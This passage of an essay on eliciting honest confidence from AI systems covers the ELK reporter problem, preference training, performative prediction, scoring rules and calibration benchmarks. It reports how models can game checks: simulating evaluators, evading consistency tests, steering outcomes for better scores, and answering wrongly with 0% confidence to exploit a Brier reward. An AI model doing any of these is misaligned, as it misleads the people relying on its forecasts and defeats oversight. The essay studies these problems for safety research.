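Training on forecasts that resolve makes a reporter less likely to copy the reviewer's confidence. If the training signal is whether attackers actually broke in, a reporter that copies the reviewer's 90% will score worse than one that uses the model's better information. Training could still produce a reporter that predicts what the people who record outcomes will write down. For an election, that is nearly always the same as predicting the result, but it may not be for break-ins that victims fail to notice or for colds in a country that doesn't count them.

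Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the argument into theorems. They use the term "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator needn't be human. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, then every system that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided the method doesn't favor any of the systems that do equally well in training.

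That second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that the bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is, and it does not cover training methods that favour honest systems. Friedl and colleagues also define an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable. In the patch example that answer is "insecure", and it counts as honest whether the system gives it a probability of 70% or 99%. Their results therefore concern which answer a system gives, and would need to be extended to cover the probability it states.

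### Giving the evaluators more to go on

One could try to defeat the human simulator by finding questions that evaluators get wrong but someone else can answer. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who operates the vault and tries to fool a second person watching. The camera software might have a hundred weaknesses. The operator exploits one, while the observer thinks of three others and finds nothing wrong. If the operator supplies the labels, a reporter that simulates the observer will get many of them wrong.

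But the operator is also human, so a reporter could match every label the operator can produce by simulating a very thorough human who checks all hundred weaknesses. It would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands.

AI assistants might teach the evaluators that physics. This would work only if people can learn whatever the model has learned with a reasonable amount of effort. Christiano and colleagues doubt that we can count on this, because ordinary training may find useful patterns much more easily than anyone can explain them. In their example, a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does could take far more resources to train than one that only predicts how proteins fold.

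Better-informed evaluators can still improve confidence estimates. A reviewer who learns about the memory problem might lower their estimate from 90% to 40%, which would cut a human simulator's error from 60 points to 10. Errors would remain where the model understands something that the reviewer and their assistants don't.

### Whether direct translation is easier to learn

Training may be more likely to produce one reporter than another, even if both have the same training error. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly. The predictor has already inferred what is happening, and translating that into words may be the most natural way to answer.

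Another argument is that a penalty on complexity should favour a direct translator over a human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason from evidence, while the translator only has to locate each concept in the predictor.

The counterexample is a very large predictor. The human simulator stays the same size as the AI becomes more sophisticated, because people don't change, but the direct translator may grow. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, the translator needs a rule for which arrangements of atoms count as a person before it can report how many people are in the room. Past some point, simulating a human is simpler than translating. So the reply works only if the model's concepts stay close enough to ours that translating between them remains simple.

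I expect both direct translation and simulating an evaluator to be fairly simple for language models. A model that has learned to predict human writing already has much of what it needs to simulate an evaluator. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites experiments in which probes found a simple pattern in a model's activations separating true statements from false ones, but also evidence that such signals carry over poorly between datasets. If a robust pattern of this kind exists, like the one sought in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), direct translation could be very simple.

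Rewarding speed in training might favour the translator more reliably than rewarding simplicity does. A direct translator can reuse the hard reasoning the predictor has already done, whereas a human simulator has to reason afresh from the video. Christiano and colleagues have a counterexample here too, in which the training questions are too easy for this reuse to matter, but they consider the idea more promising. It depends on assembling training questions for which translating is the fastest way to get the right answer.

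Another idea is to look for inconsistent answers. An experimenter could add a comment to the patch that makes the memory problem obvious to the reviewer, without changing the code. The human simulator's 90% would fall sharply, while the direct translator's 30% should barely change. The experimenter can run this test without knowing whether the patch is secure. But once developers train against it, a reporter can learn to look consistent without becoming honest.

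A related proposal rewards reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, since a human simulator ignores most of that state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could get around this. It could use the state as a random seed to pick one of the situations an evaluator would consider possible, then answer as if that situation were real. Over many patches like this one, it would answer "secure" about nine times in ten. Its answers would vary with the predictor's state but still reflect only the reviewer's uncertainty.

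### What preference training rewards

Much of the training that turns a language model into an assistant uses evaluators' preferences, not their judgments of whether an answer is right or wrong. In this preference training, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers then adjust the assistant to produce answers that the reward model rates more highly.

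An answer with a 60% chance of being right could be given with a stated confidence of 60% or 90%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.24 for the 60% version and 0.33 for the 90% version. An evaluator who can't tell whether the answer is right sees only that one version sounds surer. If evaluators prefer the surer version even slightly more often than not, training on their preferences will raise the stated confidence without improving accuracy.

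Jixuan Leng and colleagues reported in 2024 that the reward models they examined favoured high stated confidence whatever the quality of the answer, and that preference training led assistants to express too much confidence in their answers. In the same year, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that preference training made models more convincing to evaluators working under a time limit, but no more correct. The models in both studies are now old, but the incentive to sound confident and convincing remains wherever evaluators reward answers they cannot check.

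These findings support the premise that training on human judgments can shift a model's output towards what evaluators accept. They don't establish that the models contained better estimates than the ones they reported. A model could become more persuasive without representing which of its answers are wrong, and a direct translator would then give no better estimates.

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, make the broader claim that a language model learns how people express confidence but not how often people are right when they express it. All three work for a company that builds an alternative kind of model, and they argue from the nature of the training text without testing the claim. The claim is plausible for models that learn from text alone. It is less convincing for models that developers have trained with a proper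 scoring rule on known answers, because that training supplies information about how often the model is right.

### Confidence that changes with the persona

If a model's stated confidence directly measured its chance of being right, it should change only when that chance changes. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested this on three models from 2024: Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They used multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, from high school to doctoral research level, and presented them ten at a time. They asked for the answers in one prompt and for an estimate of how many of the ten would be right in a separate prompt.

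The researchers then assigned the models personas. The models gave high confidence estimates as experts and low ones as laymen, but their accuracy stayed about the same. At face value, the estimates depend on the persona and have little to do with the model's ability.

The wording of the prompts complicates this. The researchers collected answers by telling the model that it was an expert or a layman, but they collected confidence estimates by describing a third person, "A", and asking how many questions A could answer. A low estimate for a layman facing doctoral chemistry is a sensible forecast of how a layman would do. Surprisingly, the model still answered about as well as before when told to answer as a layman.

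The experiment on demographic personas is cleaner, because both prompts addressed the model as "you". Llama and Claude underestimated their scores under every persona, and they did so more for women than for men, and more for people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than for those in between. Accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4o's estimates were nearly uniform across groups. (The paper's statements about race conflict: its introduction has Asian personas as more confident than others, and its conclusion has them as underconfident.)

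Even without personas, the same model can give quite different estimates for the same questions. When GPT-4o answered doctoral-level chemistry questions and estimated its accuracy in the same prompt, it estimated 69% and scored 39%. When the researchers asked for the estimate separately, it estimated 51% and scored 38%.

So at least some stated confidence reflects what a certain speaker would be expected to state, or how the question was worded. That counts against reading it as direct translation, but it isn't quite human simulation either. A human simulator reports what the evaluator would believe about the answer, while these models were following an instruction about whom to imitate. Testing for human simulation would require keeping the persona fixed and varying what the evaluator knows.

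The results also raise doubt about whether a model has a single estimate to translate. *Not One Belief* cites a study of two language models in conversation, where one model's assertion could shift the other's internal representation of whether a claim was true. That shift might be reasonable if the assertion was evidence. But if a model's internal estimate changes whenever someone contradicts it, "the model's own 30%" may only be its estimate at one point in a particular conversation.

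### Separating "someone said this" from "this is true"

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose separating facts from opinions in the training data. Their design, Scientist AI, assigns probabilities to statements and has no goals of its own. Before training, another process rewrites the data. It records direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements as facts, and nearly everything else as communication acts, which state that a certain source made a certain claim at a certain time. For example, it records a claim from the Flat Earth Society as something the society stated in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false.

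The system must then explain the records. Whenever a source asserts something, the possible explanations must include a separate statement that the assertion is true, and the system must give that statement a probability. After training, a user can ask separately whether a reviewer would approve the patch and whether the patch is secure. The system might answer 90% and 30%, while a human simulator would have only the 90% estimate of the reviewer's approval.

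Whether the second answer is accurately named depends on the evidence. Suppose reviewers approve 900 of 1,000 patches. Perhaps 900 patches are secure and the reviewers are always right. Or perhaps 300 are secure, and reviewers approve 97% of the secure patches and 87% of the insecure ones, which also gives 900 approvals. In that case, an approval should raise the probability that a patch is secure only from 30% to about 32%. The approvals alone can't show which case is true, but crash logs and records of break-ins could.

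Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will tend to be the better explanations because one fact can account for many records at once. A security hole in a software patch, for example, would explain the crash logs, an attacker's boast and a hurried correction a week later. The assumption is plausible for software, but much less so for questions where the only evidence is what people have written. In those cases, "this is true" and "people generally accept this" would predict the same records, so the system could attach either meaning to the words "this is true". Bengio and colleagues say that experiments must confirm the assumption. Where the evidence for a statement's meaning is weak, they want the system to express uncertainty or decline to answer.

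Their 2026 results are mathematical and conceptual. They argue that with enough computation the system approaches the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and its data. For statements that nobody could observe, they claim only that the system would correctly judge whether the posterior probability falls inside a given range. The posterior can be far from the truth if the data are thin or the starting assumptions poor. Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They list what the process that rewrites the data must achieve but don't supply a finished algorithm for it.

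The Scientist AI paper also accepts that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is only partly solved, since a system might hold information that it can't put into statements. Friedl and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote that paper, note that their results apply to systems of this kind. The two papers are compatible because the theorem about error-free evaluators assumes that training favours neither an honest system nor a simulator, while Scientist AI is an attempt to make training favour the honest system. Whether it succeeds depends on whether facts are the better explanation of the data, which is close to the earlier question of whether direct translation is simpler.

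A working version would at least allow a new check of whether the system distinguishes "a reviewer would approve this" from "this is secure". If it gave both nearly the same probability even for patches that had fooled reviewers, that would suggest it doesn't. A consistent gap would be encouraging, although it wouldn't show that the 30% was right.

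## Scoring rules when the forecaster can influence or profit from the outcome

Suppose a central bank publishes an AI system's forecast of the chance of a recession. If the forecast is high, firms may postpone hiring and investment, which makes a recession more likely. Researchers call this performative prediction, a situation where making a prediction can change reality (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). Proper scoring rules guarantee honest reports only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956 and that most work on scoring rules still makes it.

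People respond to predictions, even arbitrary ones. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people played five rounds of a game based on Newcomb's paradox. In the standard game, a player takes either a closed box alone or the closed box plus a small sure prize, and the closed box holds a large prize only if the predictor expected the player to take it alone. The AI predicted "one box" every round for some players and "two boxes" every round for the others, whatever they did. The two groups' choices diverged in line with the predictions. Players had a reason to follow the predictions, since anyone who keeps finding the closed box empty may as well take the sure prize too. Similarly, depositors who read that a bank run is likely have a good reason to withdraw their money.

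### How the guarantee breaks

The expected Brier penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the probability the forecaster reports and q is the probability it believes. The first term measures the mismatch between the two, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. Normally the forecaster controls only the first term. If the report influences the event, q depends on p, and the forecaster can also lower its expected penalty by making the event more predictable.

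Suppose that reporting a probability p of recession makes the actual probability 0.4 + 0.4p. An honest report has to match the probability it produces, so p = 0.4 + 0.4p, which gives p = 2/3. A report that is still correct after it has influenced the outcome is called a fixed point.

| Report | Resulting probability | Mismatch | Unpredictability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.0100 | 0.2400 | 0.250 |
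| 66.7% (honest) | 66.7% | 0 | 0.2222 | 0.222 |
| 70% | 68% | 0.0004 | 0.2176 | 0.218 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.200 |

The expected penalty simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2(1 − p)², which falls as p rises to 100%. The best-scoring report is therefore 100%, which is false because the recession then happens only 80% of the time. Reporting 100% also raises the chance of a recession from 67% to 80%.

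With enough resolved forecasts, people would notice that only 80% of the system's "100%" claims come true. They could start reading "100%" as 80%, but then they would react differently to it, and the formula would change.

Influence is harder to avoid when the score comes from an evaluator's verdict. In the earlier software patch example, if confident claims persuade the reviewer, the chance that the reviewer approves could be 0.4 + 0.4p. The best-scoring claim is again 100%, whether or not the patch is secure.

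### Several honest answers, or none

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with three fixed points. A newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. After a report of p, the probability of a run is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

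The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these reports is honest if the newspaper publishes it. The table applies the Brier penalty to their formula.

| Report | Resulting chance of a run | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% (honest) | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% (honest) | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% (honest) | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% score equally well, although depositors would much prefer the 10%. The highest-scoring forecast is 100%, which makes a bank run almost certain.

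Sometimes no honest report exists, because every possible report leads to a different probability from the one reported. In a simplified example from Boeken and colleagues' paper, officials order social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the cases, and without it they always occur. Any report above 50% therefore makes the probability 0%, and any other report makes it 100%. A report of 50% gets the best Brier score, even though the forecaster knows that many cases will follow. No honest report exists here only because the officials' response jumps at 50%. If the probability changes continuously with the report, at least one report always matches the probability it leads to, which is called a fixed point.

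### How far the best report is from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point. The recession example shows why. Moving the report from 66.7% to 70% adds only 0.0004 in mismatch, because the mismatch is squared, but it removes 0.0046 of unpredictability. Under the Brier score, some small move away from a fixed point always pays unless the report has no influence there or the fixed point is exactly 50%. If one draws a smooth influence at random, the chance of hitting such an exception is zero. (The theorem leaves out reports of 0% and 100%, which can be both honest and best.)

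The size of the error depends on the slope, which is the number of points the probability moves for each point in the report. For two outcomes and the Brier score, the gap between the best report and the resulting probability is at most the slope times the report's distance from 50%. In the recession example, this limit is 0.4 × 50 = 20 points, which equals the gap between the report of 100% and the resulting probability of 80%. With a slope of 0.05, the gap would be at most 2.5 points, so scoring rules still work tolerably well when influence is weak.

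The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, does better in this example. The best report is then about 82%, and the recession happens about 73% of the time.

For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that exponential scoring rules can make the gap arbitrarily small. These rules penalise small misreports heavily compared with what the forecaster gains from a more predictable event, but the penalties are very uneven. To keep the gap within 1 point at a slope of 0.4, an exponential rule has to penalise a small misreport at 67% nearly 800 times as much as the same misreport at 50%, so a model trained on it might forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. Any rule with such a tight guarantee has this drawback in some form. Exponential rules also still favour some honest answers over others. One that rises with p would favour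 the 90% bank run over the 10% one, while its mirror image would favour the 10% one.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for every influence of a given strength. Different honest reports can have the same expected score, so a forecaster can move between them and lose little. The proof constructs an influence under which such a move makes the outcome more predictable. For weak influence, the remaining gap is at least proportional to the slope.

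Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated the Brier score with five outcomes, using a different random linear influence of the forecast on the outcome in each of 1,000 runs, 948 of which finished. The distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10, equivalent to wrongly moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the runs, the distance was above 0.138, equivalent to moving about 10 points. Nobody knows how closely these random influences resemble real ones.

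These results assume that the system has beliefs, knows how its reports affect the outcome, and chooses the report with the best expected score. They also assume that someone can judge the outcome objectively. These conditions may not hold for a current language model, so the results describe what a scoring rule rewards but may not predict what a given model will do.

### Stakes outside the score

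A forecaster can also profit from the number it reports, even if the report has no effect on the event. Suppose it gains b × p on top of its score. Its expected penalty is then

(p − q)² + q(1 − q) − bp,

which is smallest when 2(p − q) = b, or p = q + b/2. With b = 0.2, a forecaster who believes 30% does best by reporting 40%. The exaggeration costs 0.01 in accuracy and earns 0.02. A user who knew b could subtract the 10 points, but forecasters have little reason to reveal it.

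The exaggeration grows as scoring becomes less likely. If the forecast has probability s of being scored, the shift becomes b/(2s). With b = 0.2 and one forecast in ten scored, a forecaster who believes 30% does best by reporting 100%. If nobody will ever score the forecast, any positive stake makes 100% the best report. This is a serious problem for forecasts about distant or unobservable events, where nothing offsets even a slight reward for sounding alarming or confident.

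Such stakes are common. Preference training creates one when evaluators prefer confident answers. Companies may care about the event as well as the forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that firms whose predictions strongly influence people can steer them towards more profitable outcomes. In prediction markets, where traders bet on events and the price serves as a forecast, a rich trader might accept losses to make a candidate look likely to win. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated how traders with large budgets can distort the price in an election market. Their model was stable across a broad range of settings, and trading tended to regulate the price. In a real market, traders who correct a wrong price profit when the event resolves, so they have much less incentive to correct it if the event never resolves.

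A stake in the event matters only when the forecaster can influence it. Otherwise the expected gain from the stake is the same whatever the forecaster reports. In the recession example, suppose the forecaster loses an extra 0.5 if the recession happens. Its best report then drops from 100% to 50%, while the resulting probability of a recession is 60%. The same system might therefore overstate or understate the risk, depending on a stake that users can't see.

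### When nobody tries the rejected option

Forecasts often help people choose between options, and people observe only the result of the option they chose. Suppose treatment A cures half of patients and treatment B cures a quarter, and a hospital will use whichever treatment has the higher forecast cure rate. If the forecaster honestly reports 50% for A and 25% for B, the hospital uses A and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the hospital uses B and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19.

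The hospital never uses A, so nobody tests the false 20%. Every forecast that anyone can score is perfectly calibrated, yet half as many patients recover, so a good calibration record does not protect against this.

The example adapts one that Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2010. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains that they proved no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee the best option to a decision-maker who relies on one forecaster and always chooses what looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to specify in advance which ones are desirable.

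The problem extends to decision markets, where traders bet on what would happen under each option and the prices guide the choice. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that choosing partly at random can restore the incentive to forecast honestly. The hospital might use the treatment that looks better 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. It would then multiply the forecaster's score by 1/0.99 if it used the first treatment and by 100 if it used the second. This way, a forecast's expected score doesn't depend on how often the hospital uses that treatment, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the choice.

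But randomising works only if the hospital actually gives some patients the treatment that looks worse. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to sufficiently bad options, and may not know the exact probability that they would choose each one. Very small probabilities also require enormous amounts of training data. Randomising doesn't help if nobody can observe what the treatment did.

Another approach rewards the forecaster according to how good the outcome is. Boeken and colleagues show that this reward can include a bonus for accuracy, as long as the bonus is too small to make a worse option worthwhile. Suppose the forecaster earns 1 for each cure, plus a bonus of up to 0.2 that shrinks with its Brier penalty. On average, it earns 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 by reporting honestly, but only about 0.41 by steering the hospital to B. This approach requires people to observe the outcomes,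 decide how much each is worth, and know roughly how much the options differ in value.

### Keeping the forecast secret until someone scores it

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle", which is rewarded only for forecasts that nobody reads, so it can't gain reward by influencing readers. Usually people read the system's answer, and the system gets no reward. Occasionally, at random, an automatic process hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome, and rewards the system using a proper scoring rule. The system therefore does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

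The system forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer. This is also a drawback, because the forecast may be wrong once people read it. If the chance of a recession is 50% without a forecast, the system reports 50%, but under the earlier formula, publishing that number raises the chance to 60%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company due to earn 6 would earn 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

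Forecasting what would happen if nobody read the forecast may be acceptable for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks about future risks wants forecasts that people can act on and so prove wrong, which makes this kind of forecast useful. The paper also proposes a variant that hides the forecast only inside the system's planning model. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that counterfactual designs remove the incentive to influence events because what happens in the actual world no longer affects the reward.

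The original design still needs the automatic process to observe the outcome of each hidden forecast. It could train on forecasts of next month's company profits, but a hidden forecast about colds in 2040 would produce no reward for fourteen years, and a question that never resolves would never produce one. The planning variant avoids the wait by relying on the model's own expectations about the future, which are what users wanted to check.

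### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's remedy is a zero-sum rule for two or more forecasters, in which each gets its own score minus the average of the others' scores. Steering the decision-maker towards a more predictable option raises all of their scores equally, so none of them gains from it.

Suppose two forecasters advise the hospital, which believes the more favourable forecast for each treatment. If one reports 20% for treatment A and the other honestly reports 50%, the hospital still uses A. The dishonest forecaster has an expected penalty of 0.34 against its rival's 0.25, so it ends up 0.09 behind. If both report 20%, the hospital uses B and they tie. But either could switch to 50%, bring the hospital back to A and finish 0.09 ahead. An agreement to mislead the hospital is therefore unstable unless the forecasters can bind themselves to it.

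Hudson proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can give this guarantee. The guarantee covers the option people choose. Honest reports on rejected options don't lower a forecaster's score, but they usually don't raise it either. The proof also assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption about rival AI systems, especially on hard questions.

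A toy experiment supports the idea. Hudson trained small models to predict the outcomes of eight possible actions, and the training let them profit from influencing which action a simulated decision-maker took. Ordinary training made the models very accurate about the chosen actions, but their accuracy across all actions rose and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy and results both kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced this influence in models that had already learned to exert it.

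Someone still has to see the outcome to know which forecaster won. If no one can see it, we can only compare the forecasts with each other, as in peer prediction, and forecasters that make the same mistake will still agree.

### Conditional forecasts and repeated outcomes

Boeken and colleagues suggest asking what will happen under each possible response to the forecast. In the Covid-19 example, the system would give the chance of many cases under each policy. The correct answers are 0% with distancing and 100% without it, and publishing them doesn't make them wrong. This works only if the forecast affects cases through the officials' decision alone. If a frightening forecast also leads people to stay home without being told to, publishing it can change the correct answers.

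Conditional forecasts ensure that a correct answer exists, but the forecaster can still gain by misreporting it, as with treatments A and B. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot solve this problem in general.

The usual penalty is the sum of mismatch and unpredictability. Their more general solution removes the reward for predictability by scoring only an estimate of the mismatch. In the recession example, the mismatch is (0.6p − 0.4)², which is zero only at the honest forecast of 2/3. Estimating it requires several outcomes that follow the same forecast. Suppose a system reports 100% for ten similar cases and the event happens in eight of them. The raw mismatch is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Subtracting 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 9 to correct for chance variation leaves an estimated penalty of about 0.022.

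This approach suits daily traffic forecasts much better than a forecast about one bank or one year. It also gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one honest answer over another, so forecasting a 90% chance of a bank run would score as well as forecasting 10% if both were honest. Forecasts about options that nobody takes still can't be scored.

### Training that treats the outcome as given

Developers can also train a system to match outcomes without rewarding it for changing them. Suppose the system reports a 50% chance of recession, and recessions then happen 60% of the time. Training treats the 60% as given and moves the report to 60%. The new report raises the frequency to 64%, so training moves the report again, and this repeats until both settle at about 66.7%. The report is then stable, meaning that training no longer moves it. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable reports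 are exactly the fixed points, which are the reports that match the outcome frequencies they produce.

In the bank example, this kind of training leads to the 10% forecast if it starts below 60% and to the 90% forecast if it starts above. An arbitrary starting point could therefore produce a bank run, even though no incentive pushes the system towards one.

Whether training rewards a forecaster for influencing outcomes depends on details that are easy to miss. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that ordinary gradient training on observed outcomes does not reward influence, while policy-gradient training, which tries out reports and reinforces those that score well, does. Selection can also reward influence, since a company that trains ten versions safely and keeps the one with the best score may choose the version that makes events most predictable. Hudson adds that a model trained only on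 historical data might still start exploiting its influence once it has learned that people are reading its forecasts.

Training is stable only if there are outcomes to move the reports towards. A system trained this way on questions that resolve might remain honest on those that don't. It could look for a fixed point in its own beliefs without waiting for an outcome. Its report would then match its beliefs, but people could not check whether those beliefs were accurate.

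### Whether trained models exploit their influence

Language models can influence whether their own answers are right, and some have already learned to exploit this. If training rewards a model only for how accurate its stated confidence is, the model can answer wrongly on purpose, state 0% confidence, and get a perfect Brier score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models trained with only a Brier or logarithmic reward had answer accuracy near zero.

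Adding a reward for correct answers can remove the incentive to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method that gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. If an answer has a chance r of being right and the model honestly reports r as its confidence, the expected reward is r − r(1 − r) = r², so answers that are more likely to be right always earn more on average. With a logarithmic penalty instead, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns more on average than an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

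*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) compared models trained with the Brier score and the log score on a toy task of predicting the next draw from earlier ones. In its sample outputs, the Brier-trained model gave a real answer with 25% confidence, while the log-trained model answered "−1" with 0% confidence. On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, the log-trained model kept reasonable accuracy and showed no sign of this behavior. So a model doesn't always learn to cheat when the scoring rule rewards it, at least within one training run.

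No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a trained model influencing outside events, such as markets or elections, to improve its forecasting score. Hudson's toy models did learn to steer decisions, but Hudson had built that incentive into their training, so the risk is still theoretical for real forecasting systems.

Detecting such influence requires testing whether outcomes depend on the forecasts people receive. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) addresses this problem with intervention tests. Testing only the people who already use a system could mislead. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which the people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population makes them false.

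## Experiments on calibration as questions get harder

Researchers who cannot check a model's answers to the hardest questions can still measure how its calibration changes as questions get harder. They keep the model and prompt fixed, ask increasingly hard questions whose answers they know, and compare how fast accuracy and confidence fall. If accuracy drops from 90% to 50% while average confidence drops only from 90% to 80%, the model is 30 points overconfident on the harder questions, and the gap might be larger on questions that are harder still. The prompt has to stay fixed because wording alone can change stated confidence, as the persona experiments showed.

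People are too sure of their answers to hard questions and not sure enough of their answers to easy ones. Psychologists described this pattern in the 1970s and called it the hard-easy effect.

### Guessing when someone will die

Most tests of difficulty compare different kinds of question, such as logic puzzles and science trivia, so difficulty varies along with subject matter. Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to separate the two. It gives a model an American's sex and current age and asks it to guess the person's age at death. The model must also state how likely its guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the actual probability. If a model guesses 78 for a 25-year-old man, with a window of five years either side, the tables show what share of such men die between 73 and 83. Narrowing the window makes the question harder without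 changing anything else.

The researchers registered their plan in advance and tested eleven models, all now old, from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On the hardest questions, which had a one-year window, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the actual chance of success was 9.6%. On the easiest, which had a 20-year window, confidence was 80.5% and the actual chance was 92.0%. Confidence therefore rose by 46 points while the actual chance rose by 82.

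Michael and colleagues measured how many points overconfidence grows for each point of added difficulty, and this slope varied widely between models. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as accuracy, and a slope of 1 means it hardly falls at all. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, and its confidence averaged about 80% while its accuracy was 53%. DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053. The average slope was 0.73 for the six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models, which developers have trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

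Some of the reasoning models may have remembered the life tables. The researchers used another model to check for this, and it found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from OpenAI's o3. But memory can't explain the whole difference. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, showed strong evidence in only one answer and still had a slope of 0.18, while GPT-4o showed none and had a slope of 0.60. The hard-easy effect also remained when the researchers kept only answers with no sign of memorised tables.

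### How noise can produce the same pattern

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can show a hard-easy effect. Suppose half the questions are hard and half are easy, and a forecaster gets 50% of the hard ones and 90% of the easy ones right, but can tell which kind a question is only 80% of the time. It gets 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82% of the questions that look easy right, and 58% of those that look hard. It states these percentages as its confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated.

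If we sort the questions by how hard they really are, average confidence on the hard ones is 0.8 × 58 + 0.2 × 82 = 63%, which is 13 points too high. On the easy ones it is 77%, or 13 points too low. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an imperfect estimate to lie closer to the average than the thing it estimates.

Michael and colleagues accept this as the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect and don't claim to have ruled it out, but their design removes one version of the problem. If researchers sort questions by a model's own score, some questions are classed as hard only because the model was unlucky, and the model then looks overconfident on them. LifeEval bases difficulty on life tables instead. The researchers also departed from their registered plan and scored each guess by its actual probability of success, taken from the same tables, so luck doesn't affect the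 scores.

LifeEval also states the window in the question, so a model doesn't have to infer how hard the question is. A guess at a young man's age at death could be within one year 34% of the time only if about a third of all men died at three consecutive ages.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is another way to tell harmless noise from real miscalibration. The forecaster in the example has an ECE of zero. On LifeEval, the chat models averaged 0.150, so their confidence did not match their accuracy. The reasoning models averaged 0.037, which is much closer to the forecaster's zero.

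But if all the questions that nobody can check come from the hard half, even the calibrated forecaster will be 13 points overconfident on them.

### What "unknowable" means in ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested newer models on 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. A quarter of the questions were spatial puzzles, a quarter were exact calculations, and a quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest were "unknowable". The fifteen entries included GPT-5 three times, at different levels of reasoning effort.

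Someone who guesses at random and always says 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models scored higher, which is worse. This is a harsh comparison, because a forecaster who is right 67% of the time and always says 67% scores 0.22. Claude Opus 4.1 was right 67% of the time and scored 0.191, so its confidence carried some information. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 55% of the time and scored 0.367, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 55%.

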